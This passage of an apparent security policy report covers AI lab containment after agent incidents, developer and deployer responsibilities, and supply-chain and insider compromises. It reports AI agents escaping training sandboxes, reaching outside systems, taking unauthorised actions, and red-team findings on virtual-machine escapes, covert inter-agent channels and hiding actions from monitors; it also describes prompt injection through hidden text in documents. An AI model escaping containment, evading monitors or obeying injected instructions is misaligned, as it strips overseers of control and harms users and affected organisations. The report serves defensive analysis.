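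OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the arrangements after the restart. Frontier models train without live internet access, in restricted sandboxes inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that separate the work from the physical machine. Further barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models keep looking for ways through these barriers, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

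OpenAI also changed how it stops a run. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a central system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, without each research team having to build its own off switch. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. These changes directly address the September failure. However, the 35 seconds start with the order, so a slow human decision could still account for most of the delay.

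OpenAI sets the strictest limits on its models during training. Once employees start using a model for their own work, it may have access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on real-time monitoring and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as intended. The restrictions are looser for these working agents, although they most closely resemble human insiders.

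### What OpenAI's own agents found

Before resuming in October, OpenAI tested its containment with teams of agents built on its most capable cybersecurity models. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* describes how OpenAI gave the agents isolated copies of its infrastructure, along with code and configuration details. The agents' goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal security boundaries.

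According to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. But they found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a way for supposedly separated agents to communicate. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences. One layer of isolation was not enough, and the test supports the agencies' advice to assume that agents will find weaknesses.

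The test does not show how often an agent would try to escape without instructions, because OpenAI told these agents to attack. OpenAI also gave them inside information that an ordinary agent might lack, which made the test harder for the defences in that respect. The main result does not rule out escape routes that were difficult to use or that the monitors would have noticed. A later model might succeed where these agents failed, which is a good reason to repeat the test.

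In a separate review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

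OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to intervene. But OpenAI ran the replay after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar one.

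### Whether attackers and human error are the larger risk

Critics of this view can argue that an agent's own initiative is a smaller danger than outsiders who manipulate it or people who set it up badly. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that organisations commenting to NIST broadly agreed that the leading threat was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. The finding reflects what those organisations feared in March, before the July incident, and doesn't measure how often either kind of failure happens. Many of them also wanted at least one fixed barrier outside the model, which would restrain an agent whether it had been hijacked or was misbehaving on its own.

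The evidence for human error is firmer. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three in which models had reached real systems, or about one in 47,000. An outside partner ran the environments, which had an internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A correct network setting would have prevented all three incidents. The figure covers one company's evaluations, so little can be inferred from it about agents doing ordinary research with real credentials.

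People also leak credentials. In the same month as OpenAI's credential incident, CISA found cloud keys and other internal data in a public repository on a contractor's personal account. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense*, reports that the agency replaced all its administrator credentials. CISA does not develop AI, but the mistake and the response would be much the same at an organisation that does.

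Human error and agents' behaviour often contribute to the same incident. In September, someone had misconfigured a setting and a model looked for a way out. The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a weakness created by human error. OpenAI blamed both inadequate security controls and models that advanced faster than it had expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*.

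No published figures show which risk is larger. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and put the likely total above 80. About half reached an outside party. These counts depend on what the companies noticed and chose to disclose, and OpenAI warned that its reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Figures for thefts by states would be even less complete, for the reason RAND gave. The incidents show that agents can cause serious harm without an attacker, which justifies restricting them but not moving money away from defences against people.

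### What tight limits cost

An agent that must ask permission for every file is not much use for a day-long task. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes posts in which an anonymous OpenAI security engineer explained that training also needs many tools and outside resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

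In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, though this varied widely between tasks. It also wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to research. At the time, it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's later experience weakens the claim that isolation makes training impractical. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company built an offline collection of web pages where models could still learn to browse and use applications, and said that training and most evaluation did not need the live internet. Its staff did not have to move into the data centres, because the design keeps some outside connections for running and monitoring experiments. Those connections need protection, and they make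 the design less isolated than the network Adler had in mind.

OpenAI has not published a comparison of how much work its agents complete with and without these limits. Its decision to give working agents wider access suggests that it expects full isolation to prevent too much useful work. A laboratory could measure the trade-off by giving agents the same tasks under two sets of permissions and recording how many they finish, how often they need a person's help and how often they attempt something outside the task. Until it has those results, it can start with narrow permissions and add more when tasks fail without them. For example, an agent working on the crashing training run might need access to one more set of logs, but letting it copy the weights would be hard to justify.

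## Whether developers need their own controls, and how these connect with deployment controls

The hospital and the laboratory in the earlier note-taking example need different controls because neither runs the other's systems. Developer-side controls apply when an organisation trains or modifies a model, before release, and deployment-side controls apply where the model runs and people use it. NIST plans a separate volume for developers, while the UK government and several industry groups cover both sides in one document and indicate who is responsible for what.

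### Reasons for a separate set

NIST has given only modest reasons for its developer use case. It expects the planned mapping between SP 800-53 and SP 800-218A to help developers build on their existing processes, and it notes that overlays let organisations put the most critical controls first. These are good reasons to write an overlay for developers, but NIST has not claimed that developers face risks that an overlay for users could never cover.

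SP 800-218A (Booth et al.) leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems. The only reason it gives is consistency with the SSDF and with Executive Order 14110, so its scope is weak evidence that NIST sees a natural boundary at release.

NIST's documents support two stronger reasons, although NIST has not given either as its motive. One is that developers hold artefacts that users never see, such as reward models, early checkpoints, filter code and annotators' rankings. Much of SP 800-218A is about protecting these artefacts, and most of that advice would be useless to a hospital that uses the model only through a web service. If an overlay for hospitals included it, assessors would have to mark most of those entries as not applicable.

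The other is that a developer's mistake reaches every customer. If 10,000 customers each spent a working week testing the same model, they would use roughly 200 years of staff time, mostly on the same tests, and none of them could examine the training data. The developer can examine it once for everybody. This is a strong argument for having the developer do the work, but a weaker one for a separate document, because a shared document can also assign the work to the developer.

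But an overlay written for users could mislead developers. For example, the predictive-AI outline's assumption about exfiltration during training would mislead them. A separate volume for developers is a simple way to replace such assumptions.

### Where the two sides overlap

An insurer that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on old claims for its own staff to use has training data, checkpoints and new weights to protect, even though it did not build the original model and will never sell the new one. The new weights may also reproduce customers' details. The insurer acts as a developer for a few weeks, then becomes a user. SP 800-218A, a guide written mainly for model developers, would cover much of this project because it addresses both fine-tuning and building a model into other software.

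NIST's outline for predictive AI shows the overlap more clearly. Its title includes "Fine-Tuning", and nine of its eleven sample controls apply during training. The other two deal with exfiltration and with attacks that overload a system. For three of the controls, including the one on threat modelling, NIST assumes that the organisation uses the same methods whether it trains the model itself, leaves that to another department or buys the model from a vendor. This makes assessors' work easier, but two organisations can analyse threats in the same way and still reach very different conclusions about what to protect.

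Training also continues after release. In both of the outline's examples, the organisation updates its model with results from use. A factory adds the repairs its machines turned out to need, and an employer adds the outcomes of interviews to its recruitment tool. The recruitment tool reads CVs from the public, so a fake applicant who reached an interview could add a misleading record to the next version's training data. Checking incoming CVs would protect both the running system and the next training run.

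SP 800-218A goes beyond the boundary that Booth and colleagues set. It recommends logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs to find security problems (RV.1.1), most of which appear only once people are using the model. A hospital could also follow, unchanged, its advice to decide in advance when to stop using a model or return to an older version, and to consider how to carry on without it (RV.2.2).

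The lists of risks overlap too. Pillitteri and Vassilev include data poisoning and model poisoning among the risks to organisations that only use generative AI. The insurer and the laboratory may both worry about a poisoned model. The laboratory can inspect the data, but the insurer is mostly limited to choosing its supplier carefully and testing what it receives.

This is a good reason not to sort companies into developers and users, but a much weaker reason not to sort tasks that way. The insurer needs developer-side controls for its fine-tuning and deployment-side controls for its claims desk, and it can use both. NIST already expects organisations that use several types of AI to combine overlays.

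### How other frameworks divide the work

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary set of 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI adopted a standard based on it, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which keeps the 13 principles and nearly all the wording.

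Both documents give most of the work to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, and Data Custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. An organisation can belong to more than one group. The custodian's role is useful when a hospital lets a supplier fine-tune a model on patient records. As Data Custodian, the hospital can specify how the supplier must protect the records, and the supplier, as Developer, should verify that it has built in those protections.

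The responsibilities of Developers and System Operators differ mainly in the detailed provisions, not in the principles. For example, Developers create separate environments for training, while System Operators log what the system and its users do. Of the twelve principles that name the groups with primary responsibility, eleven name both, and only the one on documentation applies primarily to Developers alone.

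The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, uses a spreadsheet instead. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with an entry for who owns each one. The alliance built the matrix on its existing catalogue for cloud services and added a Model Security domain with 13 controls. That domain covers both weight protection and prompt injection, so a reader cannot tell from its title which party has to act. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a newsletter's review of the first version, explains that the model provider owns some controls, the customer owns others, and they share the rest.

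The alliance also publishes guides for particular roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.0.3 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises model developers on controls in all 18 domains. Developers therefore have their own guidance without a separate catalogue, and NIST could achieve something similar with an overlay.

CoSAI, the industry group behind the signing proposals described earlier, is stricter about ownership. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component. CoSAI warns that otherwise, when an incident crosses several layers, the model's developer will blame the configuration, the cloud company will blame its customer, and the application's programmers will blame the model.

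| Framework | Roles | How it divides duties | Shared duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI standard | Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians, plus end-users and affected entities | The wording of each provision | Common |
| AI Controls Matrix | Model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, AI customer and cloud service provider | An ownership entry for each control, with guides for different roles | Allowed |
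| CoSAI framework | Eight, including data provider, model provider and application developer | One accountable party for each component | Others may help, but only one is accountable |

CoSAI's rule works best for components that are easy to separate, such as a login system. It is harder to apply to a model's behaviour, which depends on training, the instructions the application adds and the documents the customer supplies. For the safe use of tools, CoSAI gives the makers of agent platforms primary responsibility and application developers supporting responsibility. One party is still in charge, but a contract would have to define "supporting".

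Under the UK code, the insurer in the earlier example is both a Developer and a System Operator, because it adapts a model and then deploys it. Its position under the other two frameworks is less clear. CoSAI's model providers include organisations that significantly modify a model for distribution, while its application developers make at most light changes, such as writing prompts. An insurer that retrains a model heavily but keeps it in-house fits neither description well. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* page also defines a model provider as one that distributes its models. If the insurer concludes that it is only a customer, it may leave its checkpoints unprotected.

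More than two parties are often involved. The alliance's orchestrated service provider runs a platform between the laboratory and the application, and someone else may own the machines. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how NIST's draft SP 800-239 splits responsibility in a shared data centre among the operator, its tenants or users, and the model's owner. The draft emphasises the operator's duties most. A hospital may therefore depend on several companies it has no contract with, and has to rely on its own supplier to pass demands and warnings along.

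### What has to cross the handover

Deployers need facts about a model that only its developer has, and the developer needs to know what happens to the model once it is in use. The table combines items from SP 800-218A and the UK code with examples of how to use them.

| Information | Sender | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures and version numbers | Developer | Confirm which model it has and notice a change |
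| Provenance | Developer | Find out whether a newly discovered bad dataset or library affects the model |
| Known limits and unresolved threats | Developer | Keep unsuitable tasks and data away from the model |
| Test methods and results | Developer | Repeat important tests and look for what they missed |
| Vulnerability notices and updates | Developer | Update, restrict or stop using the model |
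| Incident reports | Deployer | Reproduce the fault and warn other customers |
| Usage evidence, such as changes in error rates | Deployer | Spot problems that were absent from the tests |

Hashes and signatures help only a deployer that receives the model file. A hospital that uses the model over the internet cannot check the weights because it never receives them. It has to rely on version numbers and on the developer not changing the model without notice. The UK government asks developers to help operators cope with changes, for example by offering previews and keeping versions separate. The hospital could also send the same 200 test questions every morning and investigate if the answers change.

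Provenance is harder to agree on. Booth and colleagues recommend sharing the provenance of software components, but only suggest that developers consider disclosing where training data came from. The UK code is voluntary, but it requires developers who follow it to record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It also recommends that the record include at least the source, such as the address of each page, and the time of collection, and that developers make their documentation available to operators. A complete list of sources could help attackers choose which pages to poison next, and competitors would also want to see it. A developer could keep the list private and answer specific questions, such as whether it collected a given website in March, but the customer would have to trust the answer.

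Warnings about known limits may be the most useful item in the table, because the deployer can use them to see which risks its own controls must address. Under the UK code, developers must tell operators about AI security threats that the developers cannot resolve, and operators must pass the information on to end-users. The warning should cover the likely effects and what to do about them. A warning that the model may follow instructions hidden in documents is more useful if it adds that this happened in 20 of 1,000 tests, mostly in long documents. Those details would help a hospital decide whether the model should read referral letters unsupervised.

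The code requires developers to release hashes for model components they share with others but, oddly, only recommends sharing test findings. The hospital can use a hash to check that it has the right file, but a test report might give it reason not to use the file. Even a good report covers only the conditions of the test. A laboratory may have tested its model as a chatbot, while the hospital wants to connect it to patient records. The code therefore requires operators to test the system before deployment, with the developer's support.

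Developers must also provide security updates "where possible". The qualification is reasonable because the developer may be able to remove a fault only by retraining, which may cause new faults. The code requires a contingency plan for such cases. For example, the developer might block certain requests for a few weeks while the hospital switches off the affected feature.

The flow of information from operators back to developers gets less attention. The UK code requires operators to keep logs, and both developers and operators to publish a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities, but no provision requires operators to send developers incident reports. Booth and colleagues ask developers to collect reports from customers, investigate credible ones and make sure customers know how to submit them. Even then, a developer may not learn of a problem if a customer notices something odd and decides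 it isn't worth mentioning.

Customers may not report faults because their logs may contain medical records or because a report may amount to admitting a breach. A contract could make reporting easier by asking only for the minimum, usually the model version, the time, the settings and a short input that reproduces the fault with personal details removed. The version matters most because engineers may examine the wrong weights if the developer replaced the model on Monday and the customer reports only that the fault occurred "this week".

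### Three faults traced through both sides

The table follows three faults through a laboratory and a hospital that uses its model.

| Fault | What the developer can prevent | What the deployer can catch | What neither can fix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | Tampering with stored data, and some poisoned material from outside | Strange behaviour in its own tests or logs | Tracing the behaviour to its source and removing it from the model |
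| Stolen weights | Many routes to copying, through access limits and caps on outgoing data | Copying from its own servers, if it hosts the weights, but little otherwise | Recovering every copy, which may be impossible even together |
| Malicious instruction in a document | Some of the model's tendency to obey it | Suspicious documents, and actions outside the model's permissions | The model's remaining tendency to mistake text for a command |

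Suppose someone has planted web pages that teach the model to recommend a dangerous dose whenever a note mentions a particular clinic. The laboratory may miss this, because its testers have no reason to type that clinic's name. The hospital might notice within a day, but it cannot search the training data. If the hospital reports the clinic's name, the laboratory can search for pages that mention it, check when it collected them and work out which models it trained on them. In the meantime, the hospital can return to an older version of the model, if the laboratory still offers one that it did not train on the same pages. The UK government wants detailed records of data sources because it expects developers to discover most poisoning after training, if at all.

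How developers and deployers divide responsibility for preventing weight theft depends on where the weights are stored. A hospital that sends requests to the developer's servers can do almost nothing to prevent a theft and may never hear of one. A cloud company that holds a copy of the model for its customers has to protect it as carefully as the developer does, because a thief will choose whichever copy is easier to reach. In that case, access limits and caps on outgoing data are deployment controls as well as developer controls.

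Stealing a model's weights can hurt customers even if the original model keeps working normally. The thief can try millions of inputs on the stolen copy without the laboratory seeing, then attack the hospital with the ones that defeat the model's safeguards. The laboratory's plan for a theft should therefore include telling customers promptly, so that they can tighten permissions and watch for unfamiliar attacks.

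Defending against malicious instructions requires the most cooperation between the laboratory, the hospital and the hospital's software supplier. A referral letter might contain white text on a white background telling the model to send the patient's history to an outside address. The doctor would not see this text, but the model would read it. The laboratory can train the model once, for everybody who uses it, to be less likely to obey such instructions. Only the hospital and its software supplier can decide whether a program that summarises letters should be able to send messages.

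CoSAI works through a similar case, in which an attacker gets a company's chatbot to reveal personal data, and divides it among four parties:

- **The model's developer** is accountable for how easily malicious instructions sway the model, and for documenting known weaknesses.
- **The platform provider** is accountable for separating customers from one another, so that the damage does not spread.
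- **The application developer** is accountable for checking inputs and restricting the chatbot's access to data.
- **The organisation that deploys the chatbot** is accountable for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may see and preparing for incidents.

This division is sensible, but neither party can finish its part. The developer can make the model less susceptible and disclose the susceptibility that remains, but cannot remove it. Filters also reduce the risk without eliminating it. Combining these partial defences makes the arrangement strong. If a model obeys 2% of malicious letters and the hospital's permissions block 90% of the resulting actions, 1,000 such letters would cause about 20 attempts and two successes. This assumes that the two defences fail independently, but a patient attacker will look for letters that beat both.

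Customers may hold the deployer responsible anyway. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after the airline's chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares. A deployer might have a claim against its supplier, but it has to answer to the customer first. It therefore has good reason to ask about a model's limits before signing a contract.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

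Publishing a model's weights moves many of these duties to the deployer. With a hosted model, the laboratory can withdraw a dangerous version from every customer within hours, add a filter, or check recent requests for signs of an attack. It cannot withdraw a copy on someone else's computer, patch it, add a filter to it or see how people use it.

SP 800-218A partly reflects this. It recommends monitoring the confidentiality of weights only for closed models, but monitoring their integrity for all models. The UK code includes a general caveat that some of its provisions for developers apply less to open-source models, and refers readers to a separate guide for details. For these models, providing patches "where possible" may mean posting a corrected file on a download page, which helps only users who return to download it.

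Poisoning becomes much harder to clean up once other people have compressed the faulty model, fine-tuned it or built it into products, because each version has its own maintainer or none. Fine-tuning may or may not remove the poisoned behaviour. The original developer should still publish a signed notice listing the hashes of the affected files. Deployers can compare those hashes with their own files, or look for the model's name among the parent models in their bills of materials. This works only if the people between the developer and the deployer kept records.

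The UK code probably doesn't cover organisations that offer models without developing or deploying them, although the UK government expects other codes to do so. These organisations may include public hubs. Yet a hub may be the only party that knows which accounts downloaded a faulty model, so it could be better placed than the developer to warn the account holders.

Open release also has security advantages. A deployer can keep exactly the version it tested, and nobody can change it remotely. It can run the model on an isolated network, so patient records never leave the hospital. Outside researchers can examine the weights for hidden behaviour. A large hospital group may have the staff to make use of these advantages, but a village clinic probably does not.

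A clinic could pay a company to host the open model, watch for notices and apply updates. There would then again be a party that can act for many users at once. However, the company can fix only what it understands, and it did not train the model and may know little about the data. The clinic's contract should therefore state whether the company promises to retrain a faulty model, replace it or only switch it off.

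The original developer's work before release matters more when a model is published than when it is hosted, because the developer can correct a hosted model later but can't correct every copy of a published one. Under the UK code, developers must put every model they release through a security assessment, and operators must rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use.

### Which disagreements would change what people do

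The choice between a separate developer volume and one shared catalogue is mostly about how to organise documents. A laboratory could get the same instruction to restrict access to checkpoints from a NIST overlay, from the Cloud Security Alliance's guide for model providers or from a provision that names Developers. Catalogues from different organisations can also overlap heavily. Bregkou reports that a catalogue from Germany's federal cybersecurity office fully covers 210 of the matrix's 247 control objectives, or 85%, and misses only three entirely. The alliance made this comparison itself, and its published mappings do not include SP 800-53, so the matrix's overlap with NIST's planned overlays is still unknown.

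However, a firm that fine-tunes a model may have to read two NIST volumes and reconcile their assumptions, and the volumes could become inconsistent as NIST revises them at different times. A shared catalogue avoids this but makes everybody search through controls meant for someone else. The Cloud Security Alliance's approach, one catalogue with a guide for each role, seems the better compromise, provided that somebody keeps the guides up to date. Its guide for orchestrated service providers had reached version 1.1 at the end of June 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*, 2026), four months after it released version 1.0.3 of the guide for model providers.

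Disagreements about disclosure are more substantial. If developers only have to consider revealing where their data came from, a hospital may never learn that its model was trained on a poisoned source. But requiring developers to reveal everything may help the next attacker. If developers had to answer specific questions and share test findings, deployers would get most of what they need at a lower risk. The current documents don't require either.

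Joint responsibility is also disputed. CoSAI is right that somebody has to lead when an incident crosses company boundaries, and a contract that makes both parties responsible for everything invites delay. But the laboratory and the hospital both have to monitor the model, because each sees data the other doesn't. The contract can still name one of them to lead the response.

The definition of a developer matters most for the insurer and the many firms like it. If the definition covers only firms that distribute their models, a firm could train a model on confidential claims, keep dozens of unprotected checkpoints and still believe it had followed the guidance for its role. NIST could prevent this by applying NISTIR 8605C to anyone who trains a model or alters its weights, whether or not they distribute the result.

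## Whether the controls would have stopped real compromises

The guidance lacks evidence on how well controls work, and real compromises can supply some of it. In each case below, the useful facts are what the attacker reached, how long it took anyone to notice, what the organisation lost and which missing control would have helped.

These judgements were made after the event, when the weak point is obvious. The six cases are also a poor sample because they exclude thefts that victims never noticed or chose not to disclose, and organisations rarely report successful defences. For example, when a package manager blocks a malicious download, the engineer usually just picks another version. The cases can therefore show that a control was missing, and sometimes that it would have been enough, but not how often it works.

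### A poisoned package: LiteLLM

For years, attackers have used shared software libraries to reach AI developers. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, which many laboratories use to train models. PyTorch kept the real component on a separate index, but installation software downloaded the copy on PyPI instead. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux also got a program that collected files and keys from their machines. In December 2024, attackers hijacked the automated release process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, and published versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

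The attack that compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 spread through several projects in turn. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many companies, so a machine that runs it may hold API keys for several of them. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source security scanner. LiteLLM's automated build process ran Trivy. According to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, running the compromised scanner gave the attackers, a group called TeamPCP, the maintainer's PyPI credentials.

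The attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the first at 10:39 UTC and the second 13 minutes later. The second version could run whenever Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM. A bug made it launch copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, a company whose researchers discovered the malware at 11:48. Less than an hour later, the attackers flooded the public warning with spam and used maintainers' accounts to close it.

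According to Red Sky Alliance, PyPI quarantined the package after about three hours. *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026), a notice on a security mailing list, warned other projects the same day. An infostealer is a program that collects passwords, keys and similar secrets. People download LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day, an average of 425,000 every three hours. The number of malicious copies downloaded was probably much smaller, because projects set to install a specific older version still received a harmless one.

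LiteLLM's build process let a scanner reach the credentials for publishing new versions. Running the scanner as a separate job, with no publishing rights, would have kept the credentials out of its reach. This is ordinary least privilege, which SLSA level 3 also applies to signing keys. Users could have protected themselves by pinning the version they used and recording its hash. A signature check would have helped only if LiteLLM normally signed its releases in a way the attacker could not reproduce with the stolen credentials.

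NIST and MITRE both recommend vulnerability scanning, but in this case the attackers got in through the scanner. A developer should therefore vet a scanner's supplier as carefully as any other, and limit what the scanner can read.

### A supplier's release process: TanStack and OpenAI

*OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in May 2026 TeamPCP distributed 84 malicious packages through TanStack, a family of open-source tools for building web applications. TanStack found that the attackers had tampered with a cache that the project's automated pipeline trusted, without stealing a maintainer's password or tricking a maintainer into revealing one. *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this made the pipeline leak its publishing token at the moment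 it created one.

In the TanStack compromise, attackers took over the signer's own pipeline. The malicious packages came through TanStack's genuine release process, so a user who checked only where they came from would have found nothing wrong.

The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), it got into source code repositories that those employees could open and sent out a limited amount of credential material. The company did not state how long the malware was active. The repositories also held the signing certificates that show an app comes from OpenAI. The company found no evidence that the attackers had misused the credentials, reached user data or altered any software, but it had to replace the certificates, and Mac users had until 12 June to update their OpenAI apps.

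OpenAI had already had a warning on 31 March, when a workflow that signs its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, another shared library, which a North Korean group had compromised. OpenAI began to roll out a package-manager setting that blocks very new releases, along with software to check where packages come from. At the time of the TanStack attack about six weeks later, the two devices did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI writes that the settings would have prevented the download. The company has an interest in showing that its plan was sound, but its account is still the clearest evidence in any of the six cases that a specific control would have worked.

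A waiting period before installing new releases works because people often find malicious packages quickly. Three days would have been more than enough for LiteLLM, but too short for the PyTorch package, which was available for five days. Waiting also delays security fixes unless staff can make exceptions. If everybody waits, malware may take longer to find. FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack because the new version was running on one of its machines.

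OpenAI could also have kept its signing keys out of its code repositories, for example in a separate device that signs files on request. The malware would then have had no keys to copy. Both measures are ordinary software security. Checking the packages' origin would have helped less, because they came from the expected source.

TeamPCP also threatened to leak about 5 GB of internal source code from the French AI developer Mistral and asked $25,000 for it. If the group had the code, RAND's limits on outgoing data would not have stopped the theft, since even the SL5 cap of 50 GB a month is well above 5 GB.

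### Keys held by coding tools: OpenCode

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent with an online console. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reports a breach of the console that may have exposed users' API keys for those three companies' models. An API key lets a program use someone's account, so a thief could run up bills and perhaps read data stored in the account, but would not normally gain access to the model's weights. It is not yet clear how much anyone lost.

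Customers could not secure OpenCode's console themselves, but they could limit the damage from a breach by giving the tool its own key with a low spending limit and an early expiry date. They could then cancel that key without disturbing anything else. The agencies' advice to limit what each agent can access leads to the same arrangement. The breach would have been mostly an inconvenience for customers who had already done this.

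Outsiders can also directly use an agent that a developer has installed. In August 2025, attackers put malware into packages for Nx, a tool for building software. The malware prompted AI coding assistants already on victims' machines to search for passwords and keys. An assistant confined to one project folder would have found far fewer than one with access to all its owner's files.

A shared supplier can create the same weakness at several laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta used the same outside testing company in evaluations that led to incidents with their agents, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

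### An insider who stole designs: Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps processors run AI efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him access to confidential designs. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleges that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023.

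Prosecutors presented evidence at trial that a former Google engineer had taken more than 2,000 pages. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages covered Google's AI processors, its network cards and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The case did not involve model weights.

Google already had many of the controls that NIST and RAND recommend. According to the indictment, it logged file transfers, required a second login factor and looked for mismatches between where employees logged in and where they used their door badges. Ding copied text into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work.

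Google noticed another upload in December 2023. An investigator questioned Ding, who signed a statement on 8 December saying he had deleted everything. Google did not search his network history until about three weeks later, after learning that he had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. It then found the earlier uploads, some of them 19 months old.

Those three weeks mattered because Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer during them. The US Department of Justice reports that he did this less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have already signed the statement. A search of his past uploads at the first alert would have revealed the larger theft before that download.

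Google already had the logs, so the missing control was a prompt review of them. Tighter access might also have helped. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors had alleged that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose work involved them. The jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets. The law protects trade secrets only if their owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret, but measures can meet that standard and still fail to stop a theft.

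Of the four views, the one that matches protection to the attacker adds the most here, because it treats insiders as a threat and divides sensitive knowledge among them. But Ding needed some of these documents for his job, so he would still have had access to them. RAND's caps on outgoing data would have done almost nothing, because even at a generous 1 MB per page, 2,000 pages come to only 2 GB over a year.

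### An insider who disrupted training: ByteDance

In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, and sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he had tampered with code to disrupt model training. ByteDance said at the time that the tampering took place in June and July and was limited to one research project, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

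Tian and his former colleagues gave very different accounts in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Tian said that he had interfered about five times over roughly ten days because he was angry that another intern kept stopping colleagues' jobs. He used a program written with GPT to stop or freeze that intern's jobs. His former colleagues described about four months of disruption to two projects, the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku.

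They also alleged much subtler tampering. The LlamaGen team kept having unexplained failures until it downloaded a fresh copy of a language model it was using. It later found that someone had altered the weights in a shared folder. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) describes allegations that scripts used administrator rights to replace PyTorch files, then restored their original dates and permissions so that the failures looked random. Other scripts allegedly made training push the weights in the wrong direction or occasionally froze communication between machines, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026).

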